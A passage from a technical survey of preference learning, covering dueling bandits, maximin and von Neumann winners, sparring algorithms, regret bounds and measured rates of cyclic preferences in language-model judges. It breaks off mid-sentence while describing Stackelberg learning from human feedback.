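where the sum runs over the entries (i,j). (The theorem as printed has a wrong index in the midpoint, but the proof uses the right one.) If all the intervals hold, M-LUCB stops by the first T that exceeds 4Hβ. An entry adds little to H if P(i,j) is far above the smallest number in its row, because the learner soon sees that j is not i's worst rival. It also adds little if i's worst case is far from the midpoint.

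In the three-group table, excluding the known diagonal, the entries for A against C and B against A contribute 1,600 each, and the other four contribute 94 in total.

The theorem treats every entry separately, but one comparison of i with j gives information about both P(i,j) and P(j,i). If the learner shares the data, each pair needs to count only once in H, at the larger of its two terms, which reduces H by at most half. In the three-group table the reduction is only 1%, because the entries with the largest terms belong to different pairs. When i's worst rival j beats it, P(i,j) is below 1/2, so P(j,i) is above 1/2 and cannot be the smallest number in j's row. With the shared count and β = 5.5, the theorem's bound is about 72,000 comparisons, eight times the number calculated from the stopping rule.

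The second algorithm, Maximin-Racing or M-Racing, starts with all pairs active and compares each active pair once per round. It removes a pair (i,j) when i clearly does better against j than against its worst rival. It removes an option altogether when that option clearly does worse against one rival than some other option does against its own worst rival. The last option left is the winner. For very small δ, the bound on M-Racing's average number of comparisons in the three-group problem is about 875 log(1/δ), compared with about 13,200 log(1/δ) for M-LUCB, when neither algorithm shares data.

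Garivier and colleagues tested the algorithms on games with two actions for each player. In every game, the first action wins with probability 0.40 against one reply and 0.50 against the other. The second action wins with probability 0.30 against one reply, and its probability of winning against the other varies across the table. Each entry is the average number of samples over 10,000 runs, with δ = 0.1.

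| Algorithm | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-LUCB | 4,183 | 3,828 | 3,743 |
| M-LUCB with tighter intervals | 1,824 | 1,632 | 1,584 |
| The same, with a likelihood-ratio stopping rule | 801 | 754 | 721 |
| M-Racing | 1,075 | 945 | 839 |
| Search for the lowest single entry | 6,257 | 1,738 | 1,578 |

The last row gives results for an ordinary bandit algorithm that looks for the lowest of the four numbers. In the first game, it wastes most of its samples finding out whether 0.30 or 0.35 is lower, although either is enough to show that the second action is worse. The variant with the likelihood-ratio stopping rule uses the fewest samples, but Garivier and colleagues prove no sample bound for it. None of these games is a preference matrix, so the figures compare the algorithms but don't show how many human judgments a preference problem would take.

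### When somebody else picks the rival

Often the learner controls only one of the two options. For example, a user may compare the learner's answer with a competitor's, and the competitor decides what to offer. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*. In each round the learner picks x and the opponent picks y at the same time. The opponent may know the whole table and everything that happened in earlier rounds.

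They measure the learner's pure-strategy maximin regret, which in terms of win probabilities is the expected value of

Σ (v − P(x,y)),

summed over the T rounds. The benchmark is the pure maximin value v, so the learner competes with 1/2 if some option loses to no other, but with only 0.40 in the three-group cycle. Regret is negative if the learner wins more often than that.

A learner can have low regret here without finding the maximin winner. If the opponent always offers C, the best response is B, which wins 75% of the time. A learner can settle on B, with a regret of −0.35 per round, without ever learning that A has the better worst case.

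Ito and colleagues consider an uninformed setting, where the learner sees only whether it won, and an informed setting, where it also sees which rival it faced.

In the uninformed setting, the learner uses Tsallis-INF, an existing bandit algorithm. It keeps a running total of estimated rewards for each option and samples an option from a distribution that favours those with high totals. A regularization term keeps the distribution spread out, but its influence fades as the estimates accumulate. The learner sees a reward r only for the option it played. If it played that option with probability p, it records an estimate of 1 − (1 − r)/p for that option and 1 for every other option. These estimates are correct on average, whatever the opponent does.

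The regret of Tsallis-INF is at most of order √(KT) for K options in any game, and it can be much lower for some preferences.

If there is a Condorcet winner i*, the bound is of order

(1/Δ_min) × Σ (log T)/Δ(i),

where Δ(i) = P(i*,i) − 1/2, the sum runs over the other options and Δ_min is the smallest of these gaps. The constants are large, and Ito and colleagues did not try to reduce them. With three options and a Condorcet winner that beats the other two with probability 0.60, the logarithmic bound falls below the √(KT) bound only after about 1.2 billion rounds.

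If every option loses to some other, the regret has an upper bound that doesn't grow with T. This is because Tsallis-INF does nearly as well as the best fixed response in hindsight, which wins at least half the time on average against any sequence of rivals. So the learner's win rate approaches at least 1/2, which is above the benchmark. In the three-group problem, the proof's constants imply that the learner's expected wins are never more than 121 below the benchmark, and are above it after about 4,800 rounds. This result is weaker than it looks, because the learner can randomize and is compared with one that isn't allowed to. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses the stricter benchmark of the Nash value, which is always 1/2 for preferences.

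In the remaining case, there is no Condorcet winner, but some option loses to none and draws with another. Ito and colleagues prove that regret of order √T is then unavoidable if the learner cannot see what its opponent plays. Their payoff table is not a preference matrix, but a similar argument works for three responses. Suppose Y always beats Z, and X draws with both. In each round, the opponent plays Y with probability 1/√T and X otherwise. Z then wins with probability 1/2 − 1/(2√T), while X and Y each win with probability 1/2. Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of T rounds, so a learner that does not know which response is Z keeps playing it in a fixed share of the rounds, and its regret grows in proportion to √T.

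If the learner can see its rival, it notices that Z loses every duel with Y and stops playing Z after a few of them. Ito and colleagues' algorithm for this informed setting, Maximin-UCB, is the optimistic Leader again, and it treats pairs it has never seen as certain wins. Its regret is at most of order

Σ [Δ(x,y) + (log T)/Δ(x,y)], with Δ(x,y) = v − P(x,y),

where the sum includes only the pairs in which x wins less often than v. In the three-group table there are two such pairs, B against A (0.05 below) and C against B (0.15 below). A's losses to C do not count because they only bring it down to the benchmark. If the opponent never offers the rival that would expose a bad response, the learner may keep giving that response, but it loses nothing by doing so.

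| Preferences | Benchmark v | Rival hidden | Rival shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists | 1/2 | order log T | order log T |
| Some option loses to none, but draws with another | 1/2 | order √T | order log T |
| Every option loses to some other | below 1/2 | bounded for all T | at most order log T |

Maximin-UCB sees the rival, but its bound is better than that of Tsallis-INF only in some games. Suppose there are three options and the Condorcet winner beats each of the others with probability 0.60. On the −1 to +1 payoff scale that Ito and colleagues use, and without constants, the bound for Tsallis-INF is 50 log T. If one of the losing options beats the other with probability 0.60, the bound for Maximin-UCB is 15 log T. If that probability is 0.501, the bound rises to 510 log T, because it also includes a term for telling the two nearly equal losers apart. Ito and colleagues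 leave open whether one algorithm can achieve both bounds.

A learner that picks both options can still use Maximin-UCB by choosing the rival itself. The regret bound holds against any opponent, including the Follower that replies with the lowest lower bound.

### When a Condorcet winner exists

A learner may not know whether a cycle involves the best options. A Condorcet winner is also the maximin winner, even if the options it beats form cycles, but those cycles can affect how many comparisons the learner needs to find it. In the work covered here, the learner again chooses both options to compare.

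The simplest proof that i* is the Condorcet winner is to show that it beats each rival. Ignoring constants, this takes

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/(P(i*,i) − 1/2)²

comparisons, where the sum runs over the rivals. The learner doesn't know at the start which option is i*, but Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, show that finding it costs only extra logarithmic factors. Their algorithm looks for a rival against which a typical remaining option does badly. It compares all the remaining options with that rival and discards the worse half. Even a rival that is not i* can therefore eliminate many options at once.

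Maiti and colleagues call their result near-optimal because they cite a lower bound with the same sum. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) correct this in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, noting that the lower bound depends on each option's largest margin of defeat against any rival. It matches the sum only when i* is every other option's strongest opponent, which is true if preferences come from a Bradley-Terry utility but can be false otherwise.

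There is a second way to identify i*, which is to show that every other option loses to something. For each losing option i, the learner needs to find one clear defeat. Suppose i has s(i) defeats by a margin of at least g(i), where the margin is the rival's win probability minus 1/2. Ignoring constants and logarithms of K, the cost is

log(1/δ) Σ 1/g(i)² + Σ K/(s(i) g(i)²) + log(1/δ) max K/(s(i) g(i)²).

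The first sum is the number of comparisons needed to confirm the defeats. The other two terms are the number needed to find them, which falls as clear defeats become more common. A learner could rely on an option's heaviest defeat, which takes few comparisons to confirm but may be hard to find, or on one of many moderate defeats. Saad and colleagues' algorithm, FC-CWI, achieves the best trade-off without knowing s or g, and switches to the direct proof if that takes fewer comparisons.

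Suppose the Condorcet winner beats each of 101 other options with probability 0.51. Each of those 101 beats 50 of the others and loses to 50, always by 0.75 to 0.25. At δ = 0.05, the formula for the direct proof gives 3.0 million comparisons, and the formula for eliminating everything else gives about 8,200. Elimination needs fewer because it uses only the clear results, while the direct proof has to confirm 101 narrow wins. But 8,200 comparisons are not guaranteed to be enough, because the bound in Saad and colleagues' theorem leaves out several logarithmic factors. One of them is (log K)^6, which is about 9,800 for 102 options and would cancel the whole advantage.

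FC-CWI doubles its budget until it can certify an answer. In each pass, it goes through the remaining candidates in rounds.

1. For each candidate, it searches all K options for a strong opponent and measures the candidate's margin against it.
2. It also estimates a low quantile of the candidate's margins against the other candidates, between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter. This helps to protect a Condorcet winner that nearly ties with one rival but beats the rest easily.
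3. It adds the two results, counting the first only if it is negative, and discards the eighth of the candidates with the lowest scores.

When one candidate is left, the algorithm stops if a direct test shows that the candidate beats every rival, or if the score at the elimination threshold was clearly negative in every round.

Saad and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. For any given matrix, they construct a hard one with the same winner and key gaps, and show that no algorithm can do much better than the upper bound on it. The given matrix itself may be easier. These bounds are on the number of comparisons that an algorithm exceeds with probability δ. The average number can be lower by a factor of up to K, because an unlucky search can happen with probability δ and still be too rare to affect the average much.

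In simulations by Saad and colleagues with 64 options, FC-CWI used fewer comparisons than the algorithm of Maiti and colleagues. An older method that first explores and then verifies was sometimes competitive at that size, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster between 100 and 900 options. Saad and colleagues scaled each method by a fixed factor to offset overly cautious constants in the theory. The simulations therefore support the predicted growth in the number of comparisons, but the proved guarantees don't apply exactly to the scaled algorithms.

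The elimination test is valid only if a Condorcet winner exists, and the three-group table has none because every option loses to another. Given a large enough budget, FC-CWI would discard C, then B, each with a clearly negative score, and certify A as the Condorcet winner even though C beats A 60% of the time. A learner that isn't sure a Condorcet winner exists can rely on the direct test alone, but on a table like this one it would keep doubling its budget and never return an answer. M-LUCB would correctly return A as the maximin winner.

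## Learning the von Neumann winner by repeated comparison

M-LUCB finds the best single response, but in the three-group population the von Neumann winner has a better worst case. It mixes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A learner can run two copies of one algorithm against each other to approach this distribution, without estimating the preference matrix.

### Two copies of one algorithm

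The method is called sparring. Dudík and colleagues credit the idea to Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) and supply the details that the original paper left out.

1. The first copy draws an option from its current distribution x, and the second copy draws one from its distribution y. Neither sees the other's choice.
2. The judge compares the two options.
3. The copy whose option won records a reward of 1, and the other records 0. Each updates its distribution from its own rewards.

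Each copy faces an ordinary bandit problem, except that its rewards shift as the other copy learns. The algorithm must therefore be a no-regret algorithm, meaning that for any sequence of rewards, its total reward falls short of the best single option's total by at most some R that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the two copies' regrets, and let x̄ and ȳ be their distributions averaged over all rounds. For any two options k and l,

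Σ P(k,y) ≤ Σ P(x,y) + R₁ and Σ P(l,x) ≤ Σ P(y,x) + R₂,

where the sums run over the rounds. In every round P(x,y) + P(y,x) = 1. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by T gives

P(k,ȳ) + P(l,x̄) ≤ 1 + (R₁ + R₂)/T.

Since ȳ ties with itself, at least one option k beats or ties it, so the first term is at least 1/2 for that k. Every option l therefore beats x̄ with probability at most 1/2 + (R₁ + R₂)/T. If both regrets grow as √T, the shortfall from a von Neumann winner shrinks as 1/√T. This holds even if there is no Condorcet winner or hidden utility.

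The guarantee applies to the averages. The current distributions may keep cycling, so to use x̄, a learner must either store it or pick a past round at random and draw from that round's distribution.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, analyse sparring with Tsallis-INF, the bandit algorithm from the previous section. With the constants in their proof, the expected distribution's shortfall is at most 38√((K − 1)/T) for K options. For three options and a shortfall of 0.05, that is about 1.2 million comparisons. Estimating all three win probabilities to within 0.05 and solving the linear program takes about 2,900. The number of pairs grows as K², however, while the sparring bound grows as K, and the two cross at roughly 390 options. (The constants are loose, as Ito and colleagues acknowledge, so the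 true crossing point is probably much lower.)

### Choosing by context

When the best response depends on the prompt or the user, Dudík and colleagues let the copies choose among N policies, each of which maps a context to an option. The copies run Exp4.P, an existing bandit algorithm for this setting. Regret is again measured against the best single rival in hindsight, here a policy, and is at most of order √(KT log(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Increasing N from a thousand to a million raises the bound by only about 30% at δ = 0.05, but Exp4.P must store a weight for every policy.

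Their other two algorithms avoid these weights by calling a classification algorithm, which finds the policy with the lowest total loss on a list of examples. The learner compares random pairs for m rounds, computes an approximate von Neumann winner from the results, and plays it from then on. The first stage adds up to m to the regret, and the second adds T times an error of order K√(log(N/δ)/m). Choosing m to balance the two makes the regret grow as T^(2/3). These algorithms are efficient only in the sense that their running time is polynomial. With 10 options, a million rounds and a million policies, the formula for the faster one gives about 84 billion calls to the classification algorithm, ignoring constants.

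Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, recover √T regret with a practical kind of subroutine and a stricter benchmark. Their benchmark, best-response regret, compares the learner in each round with the best reply to that round's distribution. Suppose a learner in rock, paper, scissors plays rock against rock, then paper against paper, then scissors against scissors, and repeats. Any fixed option wins half its duels against this sequence, so the learner has no regret by the definition of Dudík and colleagues, but a competitor who knows the pattern wins every time. Low best-response regret rules this out. It also ensures that the distribution from a randomly chosen round is close to a von Neumann winner without any averaging.

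In exchange, the learner must start with a class of functions that contains the true win probabilities for every context. It must also have a regression algorithm whose total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most B. The regret is then of order √(KTB). With a single context and no structure in the table, this becomes √(K³T), which is K times the best possible order for regret against a fixed benchmark. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that sublinear best-response regret is impossible if the class does not contain the true probabilities, whereas sparring works without this assumption.

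### When few options matter

Von Neumann winners tend to use few options, so learning is easier once the learner has found which ones. The SPAR2 algorithm of Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues (2016) therefore drops an option once the confidence bounds show that it cannot be part of the winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that SPAR2's regret against the best single option is of order √(sT) plus a constant that depends on the table, where s is the number of options the winner uses. With K = 1,000 options and s = 4, the main term is about 16 times smaller than √(KT). The proof assumes that the von Neumann winner is unique.

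Ito and colleagues remove that assumption and the elimination step. If both copies simply run Tsallis-INF, each one's regret is at most of order

√((s − 1)T) + Σ (log T)/Δ(i), with Δ(i) = 1/2 − P(i,π*).

Here π* is a von Neumann winner that uses as many options as possible, s is the number it uses, and the sum runs over the options it leaves out. In the four-option example, π* uses A, B and C equally and leaves out D, which wins 45% of its duels against π*. Ignoring constants, learning to avoid D therefore adds about 20 log T to the regret, and learning to balance the other three adds about √(2T).

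A Condorcet winner is not required, but when one exists, s = 1, the first term disappears and regret is logarithmic. Ito and colleagues prove that no algorithm with reasonable regret on every game can improve on the order of this bound in general. With a Condorcet winner, the current distributions also converge, so the learner does not have to average them.

### Tasks with many steps

A judge may compare two whole sequences of actions, such as two robots' attempts to clean a kitchen. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that sparring still works if the judge looks only at the final state. Each copy acts in its own kitchen and runs a no-regret algorithm for tasks with changing rewards, and its only reward is the result of the comparison at the end. With S states, A actions and H steps, reaching a duality gap of ε, or a shortfall of ε/2 for each player,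 takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² comparisons. For a task with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, a gap of 0.1 would take about 5 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

If the judgment depends on the whole sequence, Wang and colleagues adapt optimistic maximum likelihood. The learner again keeps every model of the environment and of the preferences that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and plans optimistically among them as it collects new data. The part of the duality gap that comes from learning the preferences falls as √(d log(M)/T) for M candidate preference models. The eluder dimension d measures how many times the learner can be badly wrong about a new comparison before it has identified the right model.

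Chance in the environment can also recreate the conflict between winning and average utility that Munos and colleagues constructed. In a Bradley-Terry example with numbers from Wang and colleagues, a good result has utility 0.85, a middling one 0 and a poor one −1.39. An action that gives the good result 61% of the time and the poor one otherwise wins 50.5% of duels against a certain middling result, but its average utility is −0.02. (The paper prints the two probabilities the wrong way round.)

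| Method | Order of the bound | Benchmark | What it requires | Needs a Condorcet winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparring with Exp4.P (Dudík and colleagues) | √(KT log N) | best fixed policy | a weight for each of N policies | no |
| Random comparisons first (Dudík and colleagues) | K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (log N)^(1/3) | best fixed policy | a classification algorithm | no |
| Regression (Saha and Krishnamurthy) | √(KTB) | best reply in each round | true probabilities in a known class | no |
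| SPAR2 | √(sT) | best fixed option | a unique von Neumann winner | no |
| Sparring with Tsallis-INF (Ito and colleagues) | √((s − 1)T) + log T | best fixed option, for each copy | both copies run the algorithm | no, but with one it is log T |
| Optimistic likelihood (Wang and colleagues) | gap of 1/√T | von Neumann winner | true models in a known class of low complexity | no |

### Playing the equilibrium of an estimated table

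Sparring copies discard information because neither uses the identity of the option it faced. A learner that records both options can estimate the preference table and compute the von Neumann winner from it. This also works when someone else chooses the opposing option. The natural performance measure is then Nash regret, the sum over rounds of 1/2 − P(x,j), where x is the learner's distribution over options and j is the opposing option in that round.

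O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, carry the principle of optimism over to this setting. The learner computes an upper bound U(i,j) for every pair and plays the distribution whose worst case under U is highest. If the bounds hold, that worst case is at least the true value of the game, so

1/2 − P(x,j) ≤ U(x,j) − P(x,j).

The loss in a round is therefore at most the average error of the upper bounds for the pairs the learner might play. Playing a pair narrows its interval. Summing the errors over all K² entries gives a Nash regret of at most 1 + 2K√(T log(2K²T²)) against any opponent, with or without a Condorcet winner.

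O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible table at random and plays its equilibrium, can have regret that grows in proportion to T. In their example, the value of the game is either 0 or −1/2, depending on one unknown entry. If the opponent never reveals that entry, the learner keeps playing too cautiously in half the rounds.

This failure cannot happen with preferences, because the value of every preference matrix is 1/2. Suppose the learner plays the von Neumann winner x of its estimated table P̂, with no optimism at all and with 1/2 entered for pairs it has never seen. Then P̂(x,j) ≥ 1/2 for every rival, so

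P(x,j) ≥ 1/2 − h(x,j),

where h(x,j) is the average half-width of the confidence intervals for x's duels with j. The proof then continues as before and gives the same order, K√T up to logarithms. Optimism matters in general games because the learner does not know how much it ought to be winning.

A learner that picks both options can use the same inequality to find a von Neumann winner. It plays x against the rival j with the lowest lower bound. This choice of j guarantees that x beats every option with probability at least 1/2 − h(x,j), so the learner can stop once h(x,j) is small enough.

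### Why regret of order √T is hard to avoid

In an ordinary bandit problem with a clear best arm, regret grows only as log T. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) shows that the standard methods do not achieve this rate in matrix games, even in fixed games with two options per player and large differences between the payoffs. None of the paper's games is a preference matrix, since with only two options one always beats or ties the other, but the arguments carry over to cycles of three options.

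In sparring, each copy sees only its own rewards. If a copy's opponent plays the von Neumann winner in the three-group population, every option wins exactly half the time, and the rewards look like fair coin flips whichever option is called A. The copy cannot find the right mix from such data, and may well play each option a third of the time. If the opponent then moves probability of 1/√T from C to B, the copy has too little evidence to detect the change within T rounds, and it loses about 0.08√T duels in total.

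A learner that plays the equilibrium of its estimated table has a different weakness. After t rounds, its estimates and its distribution are both off by about 1/√t. An opponent that knows the true table can always reply with the option that benefits from the current error, and over T rounds the learner's losses add up to order √T. Optimism, which replaces the estimates with upper confidence bounds, does not prevent this. In an example from Maiti and colleagues, the opponent first plays near the equilibrium, so some entries receive fewer samples than others. The larger upper bounds on those entries then shift the learner's distribution away from the equilibrium in a predictable direction, and the opponent exploits the shift for the remaining rounds.

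These results describe how fast losses grow, but the losses themselves can be tiny. In the three-group example, the opponent gains about 8 duels in 10,000. In one of Maiti and colleagues' games, the constructed loss is √T/400 after T rounds, or 2.5 units of reward after a million rounds.

### Turning the opponent's choices against it

An opponent can exploit the learner's error only by playing in an unbalanced way. Suppose the learner plays C too rarely, so that A does a little better than it should. An opponent that exploits this plays A more often, and a learner that observes this can shift towards C, which beats A. If the opponent balances its play to avoid detection, it gains nothing from the error.

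Maiti and colleagues used this idea to build algorithms whose Nash regret grows only as log² T for a fixed game. These algorithms need either two options per player or a noisy observation of the whole table in every round. Zhang extends the result to any finite game in which the learner sees only the outcome of each duel and the opposing option. Zhang's algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing, works in stages.

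1. It treats every pair with too few observations as a sure win, and uses the observed average for the rest.
2. It computes a reference distribution near the middle of the set of approximate equilibria, so that there is room to adjust in every useful direction.
3. It finds the rivals against which this reference only breaks even, since these are the ones an opponent could use.
4. After each round, it shifts the distribution towards what does better against the rival it has just met. The less certain the relevant estimates are, the further it may move.
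5. It rebuilds the reference whenever the number of observations of some pair reaches the threshold or doubles from there.

If the opponent plays in a balanced way within a stage, new observations soon trigger a rebuild. Otherwise, the shifts gain enough to offset the losses from estimation errors. The regret per stage is of order log T, and there are about log T stages. The theorem covers every preference matrix, including those with several von Neumann winners and no Condorcet winner. As with the pure-strategy benchmark, the learner must observe the opponent's choices to achieve regret below order √T in every game.

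The constant in front of log² T depends on the game, and Zhang does not bound it explicitly, but the threshold in step 1 gives some idea of its scale. With three options and a planned run of 65,536 rounds, the algorithm treats a pair as a sure win until that pair has been compared 5,145 times. Over nine entries, the proof allows a loss of about 46,000 wins in this stage alone. O'Donoghue and colleagues' bound for the same run is about 7,700 wins. A log² T guarantee is lower in the long run, but their older algorithm has the better guarantee for any realistic number of human judgments.

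### Logarithmic regret with a penalty

A Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength τ towards a starting policy changes the rate. To see why, suppose the learner solves the penalized game for its estimated table P̂ and plays the equilibrium π̂, and that every entry of P̂ is within e of its true value.

In the estimated game, the rival's best reply to π̂ is π̂ itself. The true table gives the rival two possible sources of gain:

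- If it keeps playing π̂, it gains nothing, because a policy draws with itself under both tables.
- If it moves to a better reply, each step away from π̂ costs it some penalty. The most it can gain, after paying, is e²/(2τ).

The worst-case penalized payoff of π̂ is therefore at least 1/2 − e²/(2τ). Without the penalty, the guarantee is 1/2 − e. At τ = 0.1 and e = 0.01, these guarantees fall short of 1/2 by 0.0005 and 0.01, respectively.

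If the learner draws both options of each pair from its current policy, squared errors fall roughly as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. Regret in the penalized game is therefore logarithmic in T, and this result does not require a Condorcet winner, a hidden utility or optimistic estimates. Wu and colleagues also use the fitted preferences directly when the data set is fixed.

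The result requires the learner to solve for an equilibrium in every round, which is easy for a small table but not for a language model. The learner also needs enough comparisons of every relevant pair. The penalty ensures this only up to the factor e^(2/τ), although the three-group population is far below that limit.

The third drawback is that the logarithmic regret is measured in the penalized game. If the starting policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, the penalized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives them with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. That policy wins 47.5% of its duels against A. A learner with logarithmic regret in the penalized game converges to this policy and then falls 0.025 per round short of the ordinary benchmark of a 50% win rate, or about 25,000 duels in a million. Every algorithm with √T Nash regret eventually does better against an opponent that always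 plays A.

### Judges who change their minds or give false answers

No-regret algorithms make no assumption about how their rewards are generated, so sparring can handle changes in preferences that would make a method based on a fixed preference table fail. Dudík and colleagues note that their √T bound for sparring holds even if an adversary picks a new preference matrix in every round.

The bound is a weaker guarantee than it sounds when preferences drift, because it compares the learner only with fixed options. Suppose everybody prefers A to B for the first half of the rounds and B to A for the second. A learner that plays each option half the time throughout has zero regret, because each fixed option would win 75% of its duels against the learner in one half and 25% in the other. Yet in every round, the current favourite would have beaten the learner with probability 75%. A designer who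 expects such shifts needs a benchmark that can also change over time.

False answers do limited damage. Suppose a saboteur controls the judge's answers in C of the T rounds, and has to decide what to do before the copies draw their options. The sparring inequality still holds for the answers that the copies received. Replacing these with the true probabilities changes each of the two sums on its left-hand side by at most C, so x̄ wins at least

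1/2 − (R₁ + R₂ + 2C)/T

of its duels against any option. If 1% of the answers are false, the guarantee falls by at most 0.02, whether or not there is a Condorcet winner.

It is harder to keep this protection and also get the faster logarithmic rate when judges are honest. Ito and colleagues cite Saha and Gaillard (2022) among those who had already done both in dueling bandits, using Tsallis-INF. The logarithmic rate in such results relies on a Condorcet winner. If a cycle leaves no such winner, the protection remains but the rate returns to √T.

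## Maximin training of language models

If every prompt had a Condorcet winner, that response would be both the maximin winner and the von Neumann winner, so training a language model toward either would lead to the same answers. The choice between them matters when preferences over responses cycle. Most of the evidence on such cycles comes from language models acting as judges.

### How often preferences over responses cycle

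Nobody appears to have published a cycle rate for people who compare several responses to the same prompt. Many data sets cannot be used to measure one because they contain only one pair of responses per prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of answers to about 300,000 questions, but reports cycle rates only for model judges.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in human votes from Chatbot Arena. This made it a Condorcet winner, although the votes violated stronger ordering assumptions. The result compares whole models, and preferences on individual prompts could still be cyclic because opposite cycles on different prompts can cancel out in the average.

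*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if raters rank n responses independently and at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Real raters agree far more than random ones. Even with many random raters, only about 9% of sets of three responses would form a cycle, and a cycle among poor responses doesn't affect which response is best.

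Model judges sometimes produce cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare the answers of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% whichever models it compared. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences across all 20 models in the study contained no cycle.

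*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also finds fewer cycles with a stronger judge. Letting judges reason before a pairwise verdict made them more accurate but also more intransitive. All these studies used judges that are now old models, so current ones may do better.

| Study | Judge | Unit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | instructions, with three answers each | 4.0% to 8.5% |
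| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | instructions, with three answers each | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | sets of three answers | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | sets of three answers | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | sets of three answers | 15.3% |

Rates of transitivity violations are hard to compare across studies. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a violation if the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie, which raises the rate for any judge that often declares ties. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports the share of documents with at least one violation among their summaries, not the share of sets of three summaries. With a Llama model judging fluency, 66.7% of documents had a violation. But each document has 16 summaries, which form 560 sets of three, so a rate of only 0.2% per set would produce that figure if violations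 were independent.

### How noise can mimic a cycle

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.7. These preferences contain no cycle. But if a researcher draws one judgment per pair, the three results form a cycle 22% of the time. Taking the majority of 101 judgments per pair reduces this to about 0.04%. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell the answers apart and mostly followed its biases, such as favoring answers in a certain position.

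Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise alone could be the explanation. They asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between jokes, people to sacrifice in a driving dilemma, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. If each item has one utility and the noise is independent, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly all cases, the data violated this condition by more than sampling error could explain, and violations remained even with the wording and the order of the options fixed.

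Preferences can violate this condition without forming a cycle. If P(A,B) = 0.65, P(B,C) = 0.75 and P(A,C) = 0.70, the condition fails, but A is still the Condorcet winner. Chawla and colleagues give one example of a cycle, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer, like the population in the three-group example. This can't be the full explanation, since their fit has just one ranking in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The items were also not responses to a prompt, so the results don't show how often cycles occur in training data.

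*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applied a different statistical test to ten models' choices between gambles. Only chat- and instruction-tuned versions were intransitive, not base models. Fine-tuning may therefore introduce some of the inconsistency, though choices between gambles may be a poor guide to choices between responses.

Trained preference models can also contain cycles. Pásztor and colleagues built one from HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people rated on five attributes. They fitted a separate reward model to each attribute and defined P(i,j) as the share of the five models that rate i at least as good as j, counting higher scores as better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and lower scores as better for complexity and verbosity. On 57% of held-out prompts, the preferences among 20 responses contained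 at least one cycle.

Each reward model ranks the responses consistently, so these cycles come from disagreement among the five rankings. Some of the disagreement may reflect a real conflict between attributes, but some is probably error, because the reward models predicted only 59% to 78% of held-out comparisons correctly. The 57% figure also includes cycles among the worst responses. The share of prompts without a Condorcet winner would be more useful, but Pásztor and colleagues do not report it. Leaving ties aside, the pure maximin value on those prompts is either 0.2 or 0.4. With five votes, every win probability is a multiple of 0.2. The value is below 0.5 because no response beats all the others, and it is at least 0.2 because the top response for any attribute wins that attribute's vote against every rival.

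The policy is trained on the preference model's outputs, so a cycle in them affects the result in much the same way whether it comes from people's preferences or from the model's errors.

### The objective for a Leader and a Follower

Pásztor and colleagues introduced Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, which trains a language model for the leader-follower game. The Leader gives a response y to the prompt, and the Follower sees y before giving its own response y′. Without penalties, the Leader plays the maximin winner, and the Follower plays the response most likely to be preferred to it.

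With penalties, the Leader chooses a policy π to maximize, and the Follower a policy ω to minimize, the average over prompts of

P(y,y′) − τ_L KL(π,μ) + τ_F KL(ω,ν),

where μ and ν are the two players' starting policies. The Follower's penalty has a plus sign because the Follower is minimizing. For each y, its best policy gives y′ with probability proportional to ν(y′) exp(P(y′,y)/τ_F). The Leader's score for y is then

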